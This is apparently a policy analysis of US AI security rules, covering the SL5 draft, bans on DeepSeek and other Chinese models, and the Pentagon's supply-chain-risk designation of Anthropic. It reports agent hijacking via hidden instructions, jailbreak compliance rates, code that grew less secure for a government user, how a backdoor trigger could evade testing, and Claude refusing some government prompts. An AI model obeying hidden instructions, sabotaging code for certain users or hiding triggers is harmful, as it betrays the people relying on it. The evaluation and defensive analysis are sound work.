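The draft also treats data as part of the supply chain. Companies must hold training text, code and prompts from outside in a separate area until software has screened them for hidden attacks, and people review what the software flags. Thiergart and colleagues concede that the best available screening cannot reliably stop sophisticated attackers. They ask companies to fund research on better methods but do not know whether it will succeed.

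### Can a company build it?

The rule restricting each enclave to one building could be the hardest for developers to accept. Developers that train a model at several sites have to exchange large updates between those sites. At 1 megabit per second, a 1-terabyte update would take 93 days to send, the same time it would take to steal that much data. The draft therefore requires people to carry large transfers on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this might make multi-site training impossible. One idea, which they call speculative, is a form of training that exchanges updates only once a day. They also ask whether several encryption devices in a row could make long-distance links safe enough to relax the rule.

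Vetting is also difficult, because a private company can use only records it can lawfully obtain, and these probably won't reveal a trained spy. Laws in states such as California and Illinois may restrict how closely the company can monitor employees. The task force has not worked out equivalent checks for people from other countries. The company's own security chief would certify its buildings, and the task force asks whether such self-certification gives much assurance. Government help with vetting and threat information would partly address these problems, and the presidential memorandum of June 2026 covers such help.

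SL5 is expensive, though nobody seems to have published a detailed cost estimate. Nevo thinks full-scale SL5 data centers would need "tens of billions" and proposes that the government build and own them. He would start with small pilot sites that run models but do not train them. These sites could serve government users and, in an emergency, house a model found to be dangerous after training.

Lost speed may be a bigger obstacle than money. Rosen says that better security means isolating systems, tightening supply chains and restricting employees' access, which could slow development. The task force replies that it wants companies only to prepare the buildings, chips and procedures now, so that they have the option of working this way later. Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, gives a reason to start early: secure data centers take years to build, while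 models improve in months.

Preparing an option is a sensible compromise, but a company has to decide to isolate a model before anyone steals it, and the six months needed to switch on SL5 are a long time in AI development. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* also warns that, on the current path, AI will probably automate much of AI research before any company reaches SL5. Companies could require two-person approval and limit access to fewer people much sooner, because neither measure needs new chips or buildings, and both would make theft by an insider harder.

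### The draft and section 1513

The SL5 draft covers many of the same subjects as the framework that section 1513 of the 2026 defense act requires, including insiders, supply chains, tampering and physical security. But the draft and the framework's strictest tier differ in important ways:

| | Section 1513, strictest tier | SL5 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Binding on a company once the department puts the rules in its contract | Voluntary |
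| What it protects | AI the department acquires, with its weights, code, methods and development data | Models each company selects, with related research, inputs and outputs |
| Goal | Protection similar to that of national security systems | Withstanding the most capable states' top-priority operations |
| Cost and delay | The Secretary must weigh them in the contract rules | Each company decides when to switch the protection on |

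A contractor could probably satisfy section 1513 with less than SL5. National security systems vary widely, and some run at impact level 5, while the full SL5 standard would start from impact level 6 and add to it. However, the draft would cover a powerful model that a company keeps for its own research, which section 1513 generally would not.

The draft also fits poorly with how the military uses AI. A model on a network with no outside connections cannot answer questions from hundreds of thousands of people on GenAI.mil. The department could ask for SL5 protection of the developer's original weights, but the copies that serve its staff would need different protection, such as RAND's sealed device if someone builds one.

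No published federal rule appears to adopt SL5, either as a whole or as the standard for section 1513's strictest tier. The department could borrow from the draft fairly easily, because Congress told the department to build on NIST's SP 800 publications and the draft uses the same control numbers. But the department would have to add a good deal. RAND studied security rules for the nuclear, chemical and health care industries and found that a working system needs capable institutions, clear requirements, compliance checks and means of enforcement. The draft supplies only some of the requirements and leaves important numbers blank, including the bandwidth limit.

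## The exclusion of Chinese AI models

Security levels and certifications measure how well a company protects its AI. The US government also excludes some AI because of who developed it, however secure it is. The exclusions began with DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, China, that is owned by the hedge fund High-Flyer and publishes open-weight models. Its app became the most downloaded in the United States in late January 2025, according to Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025).

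### Agency bans and section 1532

Individual agencies acted first. The Defense Information Systems Agency began blocking access to DeepSeek on January 28, 2025, and the Navy, NASA and the Commerce Department barred it from government devices, as NDTV Profit's *US Bars China's DeepSeek From Federal Contracts, Orders Removal From Agency Systems* reports. Several states and Australia also barred it from their own government devices. A device ban keeps the app off an employee's work phone, but it may not stop a vendor from building DeepSeek's model into a product the agency buys.

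Section 1532 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026 sets a broader ban for the Department of Defense. It gave the Secretary 30 days from enactment, until January 17, 2026, to exclude and remove "covered" AI from the department's systems, according to ETO's *AGORA AI governance tracker roundup 4*. Contractors may not use covered AI in their work for the department.

Covered AI includes anything from DeepSeek, High-Flyer and High-Flyer's affiliates. Published summaries differ on what else it includes. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532* limits the term to that corporate family and lists "covered artificial intelligence companies" as a separate category, for companies that appear on certain lists or are subject to foreign influence. WilmerHale and the Congressional Research Service read the ban as covering AI from China, Russia,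 Iran and North Korea. The law firm Freshfields advises that the section mainly targets DeepSeek's family, but that contractors must look into the origin and ownership of the AI they use. A defense contractor that uses Alibaba's Qwen models should probably assume that the ban applies. By June 2026 the department had barred employees and contractors from using Chinese models on government systems, according to Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* (2026).

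The Secretary can grant waivers case by case for research, training and evaluation, and for national security work such as counterterrorism. Without the research waivers, the department could not test the models that its adversaries use. In section 6604 of the same act, Congress directed the Director of National Intelligence to write guidelines for removing DeepSeek from intelligence systems.

### Exclusion orders

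Civilian agencies had no common rule until the government used the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. According to GovInfo, the act created a council chaired by a senior OMB official, with members from GSA, the departments of Homeland Security, Justice, Defense and Commerce, and other agencies. Mondaq's *DNI Issues First FASCSA Exclusion And Removal Order Against Acronis AG* explains the procedure. The council investigates a supplier, recommends an order and gives the supplier 30 days to respond. The Secretary of Homeland Security then decides for civilian agencies, the Secretary of Defense for defense systems and the Director of National Intelligence for intelligence systems. Each can adopt, change or reject the recommendation. The supplier can appeal to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of receiving notice of the order.

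The first order under the act, in September 2025, concerned Acronis, a Swiss security company, and applied only to the intelligence agencies. All three officials have since issued orders against DeepSeek. (The government has also turned its supply chain powers on an American developer, Anthropic.)

Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin signed the civilian order on July 24, 2026, and the Federal Register published it on October 20. ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026) reports that agencies must keep DeepSeek out of all their purchasing channels and remove it from their networks immediately unless CISA grants them an exception. Agencies had 60 days from the signing to request one, so the deadline passed about four weeks before the order was published. The Secretary must review the order every year.

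The order also applies to contractors whose contracts include the standard clause on exclusion orders. They must make a reasonable inquiry into whether they or their subcontractors supplied DeepSeek products to the government or used them in the work. They have three business days to report anything they find, according to Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026). For example, a software company would have to report a search feature that a subcontractor built on DeepSeek.

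Crowell & Moring's *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI* (2026) notes that the orders define the banned products differently. The civilian order is broader because it includes other companies' products "developed using DeepSeek implementations". That phrase clearly covers a chatbot that runs on DeepSeek's weights, but it is less clear whether it covers a model that another company trained on DeepSeek's answers.

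None of these orders names any other Chinese AI developer. Congress could close that gap by passing the No Adversarial AI Act. Members of both parties introduced the bill in both chambers in June 2025, according to *House China panel proposes ban on federal agencies using artificial intelligence tech* (Baksh and Friedman, 2025). It does not appear to have become law. John Moolenaar, the House Republican who presented it, was still recommending such a ban in November 2026, and the bill will lapse in January 2027 if Congress does not pass it.

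| Measure | Whom it covers | What it excludes | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1532 | Department of Defense and its contractors | DeepSeek and High-Flyer, and on most readings other AI from four countries | In force |
| Homeland Security order | Civilian agencies, except their national security systems | DeepSeek and products built on it | In force |
| Defense and intelligence orders | Defense and intelligence systems | DeepSeek and its affiliates | In force |
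| No Adversarial AI Act | All federal agencies | AI from foreign adversaries, with exceptions for research and counterterrorism (SecurityWeek's *Bipartisan Bill Aims to Block Chinese AI From Federal Agencies*) | Proposed |

A civilian agency could therefore still run Qwen without violating an exclusion order, although its own policy might forbid it.

### Which risks remain on an isolated machine

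An agency can use a Chinese model through a phone app, an online service or a downloaded file of weights, and the risks differ. Most of Mullin's reasons concern DeepSeek's own app and service. He wrote that DeepSeek keeps data on servers in China, where the law gives the government broad access to companies' data. Prompts from federal employees could therefore produce "actionable intelligence" on US programs. CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* points out that some of the privacy concerns could apply to American models too.

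If an agency downloads a model's weights and runs them on machines with no outside connection, the prompts cannot reach China. The order also warns that the models "may contain malware", but the research it cites found flaws in DeepSeek's iPhone app, according to IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026). An agency can largely prevent serialization attacks, which hide code in a model file, by accepting only file formats that store numbers but not code.

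Running a model on an isolated machine does not change how it behaves. A model that follows instructions hidden in a document will still follow them, though it will have fewer ways to do harm. Its mistakes can also reach other systems if a programmer uses it to write code that contains a security flaw and then installs that code elsewhere.

Dependence on the supplier is a problem that develops more slowly. Nobody can remotely switch off a downloaded copy, but the developer can stop publishing new versions or change their license terms. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China describe both possibilities in a November 20 report. Some new Chinese licenses require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models. If it lost access to new versions,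 an agency that had built its software around one model would have to keep using an aging version or pay to switch.

| Risk | The developer's own service | Downloaded weights on isolated machines |
|---|---|---|
| Data reaches China | Prompts and account details go there directly | Removed, as long as the isolation holds |
| Weak or hidden behavior | Present | Still present, with fewer ways to do harm |
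| Dependence | The supplier can cut off access or raise prices | The copy keeps working, but updates may stop |

### What the government's tests found

CAISI, the NIST center that tests AI models, published the main security evaluation in September 2025. It compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, CAISI ran DeepSeek's downloaded weights itself instead of using the company's online service. An agency that runs its own copy should therefore expect the same weaknesses CAISI found.

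In the hijacking tests, agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely than agents built on US frontier models to follow malicious instructions. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details in a simulated environment. In the jailbreak tests, R1-0528 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for the US models.

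The hijacking result matters more for most government uses, because an agency's own staff seldom try to jailbreak its tools, while anyone can send the agency a document. How serious the risk is depends on how often the US agent follows hidden instructions. If it followed 1% of them, an agent 12 times as likely to do so would follow 12%. If it followed 5%, the other agent would follow 60%. An agency might be able to manage a 12% rate with human checks, but probably not a 60% rate.

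These models are now old, and CAISI's later evaluations mostly measured what Chinese models can do. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reports that in May 2026 CAISI placed DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading US models. In 2025, CAISI had found that GPT-5-mini cost 35% less than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance, but V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini in five of seven tests.

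In July 2026 CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute tested the ability of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 to carry out cyberattacks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives these results, including those for GLM-5.2, another Chinese model:

| Test | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on exploiting 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine | 32.2% | 24.4% | 76.2% |
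| Flaws on which the model gained full control | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Average progress through a 32-step simulated network attack | 17 steps | 11 steps | 28.5 steps |

The testers turned off the US models' system-level safeguards to measure their full ability. Kimi K3's safeguards were on but did not block the attacks. The US lead over Chinese models may have shrunk since the tests. The House report describes a newer model from Zhipu that an American developer rated in September as comparable to Anthropic's Mythos Preview at building complete exploits.

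Such results are a reason to strengthen government networks, but they add little to the case for a purchasing ban, because a criminal can download Kimi K3 and use it to attack an agency that has never installed it.

### Weakness and sabotage

CAISI's published findings show that the DeepSeek models were insecure, but not that anyone sabotaged them. A model can have a high hijacking rate because its developer spent little on safety training or because the developer weakened it on purpose.

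The consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton tested more directly for sabotage by giving models the same task for different users. In May 2026 it ran more than 2,800 trials on four Chinese models and Claude Opus 4.6, using both online services and local copies. In one test, each model built an internal administration page, first for an unnamed user and then for a US government agency. Qwen3-Coder's code had roughly 130% more vulnerabilities when the user was the agency. MiniMax M2.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro showed smaller increases, while Claude's code became more secure.

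Deliberate sabotage would produce this pattern, but Booz Allen points to two other possible causes, training data that Chinese censors control and the methods developers use to steer a model's answers. It calls the results a snapshot from one experiment and does not claim to have found backdoors. The fourth Chinese model, Kimi K2.5, had the lowest overall vulnerability score of the five models, below Claude's. Help Net Security reports these results for English prompts only.

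Ordinary testing would also struggle to find a well-hidden trigger. Suppose a model misbehaves on one prompt in 10,000, at random. The chance that 2,800 independent trials all miss it is:

(1 − 0.0001)²⁸⁰⁰ ≈ 0.76

A saboteur could make a backdoor harder to find than one with a random trigger by choosing a trigger that testers are unlikely to type, such as the name of a weapons program combined with a date. A clean test result is therefore good evidence that a model lacks common weaknesses, but it does little to rule out a deliberate backdoor. The same is true of American models, although fewer people suspect their developers of wanting to plant backdoors.

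### How widely companies use Chinese models

The House committees studied Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. These are mainly commercial businesses, so the case studies do not show how many federal contractors use Chinese models, but they do show how a contractor could end up using one. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that Anysphere built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, and that this became public only after an independent developer identified the underlying model. A contractor whose programmers used Composer 2 might not have known that it was built on a Chinese model.

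Use of Chinese models across the economy is large but hard to measure. Chinese models made up 41% of downloads over the previous year on the leading website for open models. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that 60% of US usage in August on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to different models, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. Neither figure measures how much people use a model after downloading it to their own servers.

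DoorDash told the committees that it had made significant deployments of 25 Chinese model families, defining "significant" as at least $5,000 in computing costs. It said it could replace most of them almost immediately, but that replacing one that was part of a larger system could take up to six months. Cursor plans to explore phasing out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk", according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*.

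The chairs made 12 recommendations. The most important for agencies would bar all Chinese-developed models from federal systems and from work on federal contracts, with a narrow waiver process. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reports that the chairs also want to keep these models out of high-risk functions in critical infrastructure and stop agencies' cybersecurity grants from paying for them. Other recommendations include a standard for tracing where models come from, systematic testing of Chinese models and a national program to build American open-weight models. The recommendations don't bind agencies unless Congress or the administration adopts them.

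### Ban by origin or test each model?

The best argument for banning models by origin is that tests cannot rule out a hidden trigger, so an agency has to consider who could have planted one. In a letter to Airbnb, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) cited Chinese law that compels companies to give public security authorities "technical support and assistance" on request. A ban also takes less work than testing every new version, and keeping a product out is easier than removing it later. Congress had to fund a $5 billion program to replace Huawei and ZTE equipment that small phone companies had bought because it was cheap and worked.

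Uren calls the report's account of the security risks "a bit handwavy" because any AI system may have flaws that tests miss. He notes that DoorDash already treats its models' inputs, outputs and proposed actions as untrusted, and checks model files before using them. Booz Allen's results are also a reason not to judge models by origin alone, because a ban on Chinese models would have excluded the one with the fewest vulnerabilities. An agency could also trust a weak model merely because it is American.

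A ban may also force an agency that needs a model on isolated machines to accept a less capable one or negotiate with a closed developer. Uren considers American open-weight models worse than the Chinese ones, and according to the House report, the best American one is tenth in an independent ranking, behind six Chinese models. BSA, the software trade group, urged lawmakers in December to preserve access to open-weight models because they lower costs, according to Dille (2026), in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*.

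The chairs sounded more flexible in July, when their letter to DoorDash, quoted by EIN Presswire, acknowledged the practical appeal of Chinese models and called for "appropriately tailored safeguards in sensitive and high-risk applications". That earlier position seems better for contractors' low-risk work. For military systems and agents with access to sensitive records, a ban is reasonable because a single hidden trigger could do great damage and capable American models are available. The agency should still test the models it buys instead.

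Two analysts in Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens* favor purchasing rules along with published findings on security risks. One of them, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, warns that banning Chinese models for everyone could violate the First Amendment, because their developers publish them freely online. The government has much more freedom to decide what it buys.

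### Finding a Chinese model under another name

Any ban depends on knowing what is inside a product. Suppose a vendor offers an agency a records assistant and describes the model as its own. The agency has several ways to check:

| Method | What the agency needs | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for a list of components | A contract term | The vendor lies or doesn't know |
| Compare the file's digital fingerprint with published ones | The model file | Any change to the file produces a new fingerprint |
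| Compare vocabulary, structure and weights | The model file and copies of known models | Heavy retraining, or a new model trained on another's answers |
| Ask revealing questions | Access to the product | Further training can change the answers |

The list of components, or model bill of materials, should come first. An industry analyst quoted by longform.social recommends that it record the base model, every later modification, the training data and the country where the model runs. It also needs constant updating because a vendor can switch models without a new purchase. GSA's clause requires vendors to disclose changes made for a foreign government, but not the model's full history.

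If the agency can get the model's weights, comparing them with those of known Chinese models is probably the strongest check. Fine-tuning usually changes each weight only slightly, so a customized copy of Qwen still closely resembles the original, even if the vendor has renamed it. The way the model splits words into pieces is another clue, because developers rarely change it after the initial training.

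Comparing weights does not reveal whether a model was trained on another model's answers. DeepSeek has released versions of Meta's Llama that it trained on answers from its own R1 model. Their weights resemble those of an American model, although part of their behavior comes from a Chinese one. Chinese developers have also trained models on answers from American ones, so a model whose output identifies it as Claude may be Chinese.

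Many vendors offer a model only over the internet, so an agency's only technical test of whether it is Chinese is to ask it questions. Its responses on politically sensitive topics can mislead. In Booz Allen's tests, MiniMax M2.5 refused 80% of coding tasks that touched on subjects such as Taiwan's independence, while DeepSeek V4-Pro refused 8%, not far from Claude's 2%. An agency that relied on refusals could easily miss DeepSeek, the only Chinese AI developer that the exclusion orders name.

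Detection is even harder when a contractor uses a Chinese model to write software and delivers only the finished code, because the product contains no model to examine. The agency can check the code for security flaws, but it has to rely on the contractor's records to learn which model wrote it.

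## The designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk

In March 2026 the Department of Defense designated an American company, Anthropic, a supply chain risk, using powers related to those behind the orders against the Chinese supplier DeepSeek. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its Claude models for every lawful purpose. The department made two designations, each under a different statute, and Anthropic challenged them in separate courts. It won one case and lost the other, so the ban on Claude in the department's systems and contract work is still in force as of early December 2026.

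### From contract to designation

The fullest public account of the dispute is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). US defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the department used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers. The department gave Anthropic a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Throughout this time, Anthropic's usage policy for the military prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

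In fall 2025 Anthropic and the Department of Defense began discussing Claude's use on GenAI.mil, and the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in emails that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that AI enables forms of surveillance that existing law does not address. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. On January 9, 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" terms into every contract for AI services.

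Hegseth met Amodei on February 24 and gave him until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. Otherwise, Hegseth would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on February 26.

The next day, in a social media post, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Department of Defense. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred all military contractors from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei, then wrote a four-page risk memo dated March 2, and Hegseth signed the formal determination on March 3. On March 4, the day Anthropic received its notices, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to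 agreeing on a contract.

### The two legal powers

Hegseth based the designation on 10 U.S.C. 3252 and 41 U.S.C. 4713. Mayer Brown (2026) explains that Anthropic had to sue in two courts because the statutes have different review procedures. Anthropic filed both cases on March 9.

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that party may do | "Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system | "Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product |
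| Scope | National security systems and technology bought for them | Information technology products more broadly |
| Required findings | Exclusion is necessary to protect national security, and less intrusive measures are not reasonably available | The same |
| Notice to the supplier | No advance notice required by the statute | Notice and a chance to respond first, unless an urgent national security interest requires immediate action |
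| Review | Federal district court | D.C. Circuit only |

Congress enacted section 3252 because it worried that global suppliers could introduce counterfeit parts or malicious code into military systems. The Secretary must consult procurement officials, make written findings and tell congressional committees which less intrusive measures he considered. The department's regulations also require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence.

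Section 4713 is part of the 2018 supply chain act that also authorizes the exclusion orders against DeepSeek, but in Anthropic's case Hegseth acted only for his own department. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* reports that he found a "significant supply chain risk" and declared the matter urgent, which let him act before hearing from Anthropic.

The government's lawyers conceded that Hegseth had no statutory basis for barring contractors from all business with Anthropic. The military could not lawfully end its contracts with an aircraft parts maker, for example, just because the company's marketing staff used Claude.

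### The rulings so far

| Date in 2026 | Court | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| March 26 | California district court | Temporarily blocked the president's ban, Hegseth's order and the section 3252 designation |
| April 8 | D.C. Circuit | Refused to suspend the section 4713 designation but sped up the case |
| August 27 | California district court | Ruled for Anthropic on most claims and set aside the section 3252 designation |
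| September 25 | D.C. Circuit | Upheld the section 4713 designation by 2 to 1 |

In April, the D.C. Circuit weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judges managing military AI purchases during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

In August Judge Rita Lin of the California court found that section 3252 covers covert acts or hacks, not a supplier's openly stated position on contract terms. She also found serious procedural failures. Hegseth had told Congress that no less intrusive measures were available, but the record contained no discussion of such measures. Michael had written the risk assessment, although the regulations assign it to the under secretary for intelligence. Lin concluded that the stated reasons looked like a pretext and that the government had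 violated Anthropic's rights to free speech and due process. Her ruling leaves the department free to stop buying from Anthropic by lawful means.

The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of section 3252, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). But Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao held that section 4713 is broader and does not require a bad motive. They also considered any error over advance notice to be harmless. The department had sent Anthropic its supporting materials on March 19, Anthropic had responded, and Hegseth had refused to change his decision on June 3. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

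On October 13, Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the same panel or the full court. On November 18, the government opposed a full-court rehearing, saying that the case raises no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicts that the full court will take the case, because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. As of early December, the court does not appear to have ruled on the request.

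### Effects on the company, agencies and contractors

Within hours of the president's post, GSA suspended Anthropic's models on USAi, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked access to Claude. The next day, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused a request to authorize a Claude model. None of these civilian agencies had assessed a security flaw in Claude before acting. Because of the California injunction, agencies can no longer rely on the president's ban, but each may still choose another product for lawful reasons.

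The Department of Defense's chief information officer ordered staff in early March to remove Anthropic's products from all systems within 180 days and extended the ban to contractors' work for the department. But news reports cited by Lin indicated that the National Security Agency, which is part of the department, began deploying Anthropic's newer Mythos model in April. The government gave Lin no evidence explaining why it would work with a company it considered an intolerable risk.

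The section 4713 ban reaches contractors through contract clauses, amendments and requests to certify that they do not use Claude. The standard clause, FAR 52.204-30, bars them from providing or using a banned product "as part of the performance of the contract". A contractor whose engineers use Claude to write software for a military customer clearly risks violating this clause. It is less clear whether a contractor may keep an accounting program that runs on Claude and handles invoices for all its customers. National Law Review predicts that some contractors will remove Anthropic's products entirely to avoid this uncertainty.

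The section 3252 designation was narrower than the one under section 4713. According to Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, government lawyers told the California court that it would not stop a contractor from using Claude for other customers, or even from using Claude under a general license to write software for a national security system. Contractors cannot safely apply those assurances to section 4713.

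Before the March injunction, more than 100 business customers asked Anthropic about the consequences of working with it. One partner replaced Claude with a competitor's model for a Food and Drug Administration contract. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would eliminate 50% to 100% of its defense-related revenue and reduce its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. The D.C. Circuit was skeptical about the damage to Anthropic's reputation, noting that the company's reported valuation had risen above $900 billion. That valuation is weak evidence of what the full set of measures would have done, because the injunction had blocked most of them since March.

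### The department's case: a supplier with a veto

The department argues that a supplier able to restrict or alter a military tool is an operational risk, whatever its intentions. In his memo, Michael warned that the department would be operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party". Commanders need to know before an operation that their software will work, and they can't pause to settle a disagreement with its maker.

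Michael supported this with two episodes from the dispute. He said Anthropic's leaders had told the department in December 2025 that it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the two prohibitions. He also said an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Media reports in the court record identify the operation as the January 3 capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and the contractor as Palantir.

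The majority found this worry reasonable. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes Katsas's concern that a "critical defense system" supported by Claude might "fail to engage". The majority also cited cases in which Claude had refused government users' requests. Lin's order describes an episode in which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial model, which refused some prompts until Anthropic and its partners addressed the problem.

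At the May hearing, government lawyer Sharon Swingle said there was a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Thayer (2026) makes a similar argument for the America First Policy Institute in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but says Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a critical supplier reserves control over lawful military uses.

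The evidence for a veto is mixed. If Michael's account of the December meeting is right, an officer might have had to wait for a company's permission in an emergency, and that is a sound reason to choose another supplier. The Maduro episode is weaker evidence, because Amodei told the department before the designation that Anthropic did not object to that use of Claude, and Michael identified no action the company had taken to stop it.

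### Anthropic's case: disagreement is not sabotage

Anthropic answers that it stated its limits openly in a contract the department was free to reject, whereas a saboteur would have accepted the department's terms and tampered with the model in secret. The department had known about the restrictions for two years, during which it vetted Anthropic, expanded the company's work and recorded no supply chain concern.

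At the May hearing, Anthropic's lawyer Kelly Dunbar argued that a department that doesn't trust Claude can stop doing business with the company. That would be a less intrusive measure of the kind Congress told agencies to consider first. In its October petition, Anthropic said that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor", as The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports.

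The department replies that ending its own contract would leave Claude inside other contractors' products. This is a real gap, since the department often received Claude through partners. The D.C. Circuit accepted that Hegseth could make "a clean break" instead of examining every contractor's use of Claude. Lin was less persuaded, because Michael did not mention the problem in his memo and ordinary procurement rules already include ways to restrict subcontractors. The department could also have banned Claude from selected weapons and command systems first, but the record Lin reviewed contains no evidence that it considered this.

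### Does training a model "manipulate" it?

The D.C. Circuit case depended largely on the meaning of "otherwise manipulate" in section 4713. The majority read "manipulate" to mean arrange, operate or control. Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior through training, which can make Claude refuse a task and so "deny" a function to the user. The majority said the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

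Henderson read the same words in light of the ones before them. She would limit "manipulate" to intentionally subversive and deceptive acts because the list includes "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function," which suggest deception.

The majority has a good textual argument for treating the two statutes differently. Congress wrote "any person" in 2018 where it had earlier written "an adversary", and replaced "subvert" with the more neutral "manipulate". But this reading covers every AI developer, because they all arrange and control their models' behavior. A developer that trains a model either to refuse or to accept requests for malware has "manipulated" it. National Law Review adds the example of an online software company that can cut off a customer who doesn't pay.

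Because the definition is so broad, the required findings have to be the main limit on the power. The Secretary must show that the exclusion is necessary and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. But the majority largely deferred to him on both, which leaves suppliers with little protection. Henderson's reading would protect them more, though it could make it harder to exclude a supplier whose product is dangerous because of carelessness rather than deception.

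### Contract terms or speech?

The two courts disagree more directly about why the government acted. Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticizing it, while the D.C. Circuit majority found that it had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes the opinion at length.

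Katsas relied on the timeline. The department gave Anthropic a large agreement even though the company had campaigned for AI safety since its founding. It kept negotiating after Amodei published an essay on the dangers of AI weapons in January 2026, and acted only when he rejected its terms.

Lin drew the opposite conclusion from the same period because Anthropic's restrictions had been in place for two years without trouble, and the department raised the idea of a supply chain risk only after the disagreement became public. Michael's memo also lists Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the risk had grown.

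Timing alone cannot establish the government's motive, because Amodei's February 26 statement was both a refusal of the contract term and a public criticism. Hegseth's threat two days earlier supports Katsas's view, since it depended on whether Anthropic signed. But Michael's memo is strong evidence for Lin's, because Michael would not have needed to mention the press if the contract term were the whole problem. A dispute over military terms also does not easily explain the president's ban on Claude in every agency. Both motives were probably present, and the courts differed over whether the government would have acted without the unlawful one.

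### Who can actually switch a model off

During a military operation, a contractual ban on using a model in some way poses a very different risk from a vendor's technical ability to block that use. In a March 17 declaration, Michael said Anthropic might shut off or alter Claude before or during an operation. A week later he discussed only the risk from updates. By the summer the government had stopped relying on the claim that Anthropic could control a deployed model, and Lin found it undisputed that the company lacked the access to do so.

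Four facts help to tell the two situations apart:

| Question | Signs of technical control by the vendor | Signs of a contractual limit only | Claude Gov, according to Lin's order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where does the model run? | On servers the vendor controls | On servers the vendor cannot enter | Anthropic supplies the model but cannot access or shut down the deployed copy |
| Who installs updates? | The vendor, automatically | The agency, after testing | The department decides when to deploy a new model |
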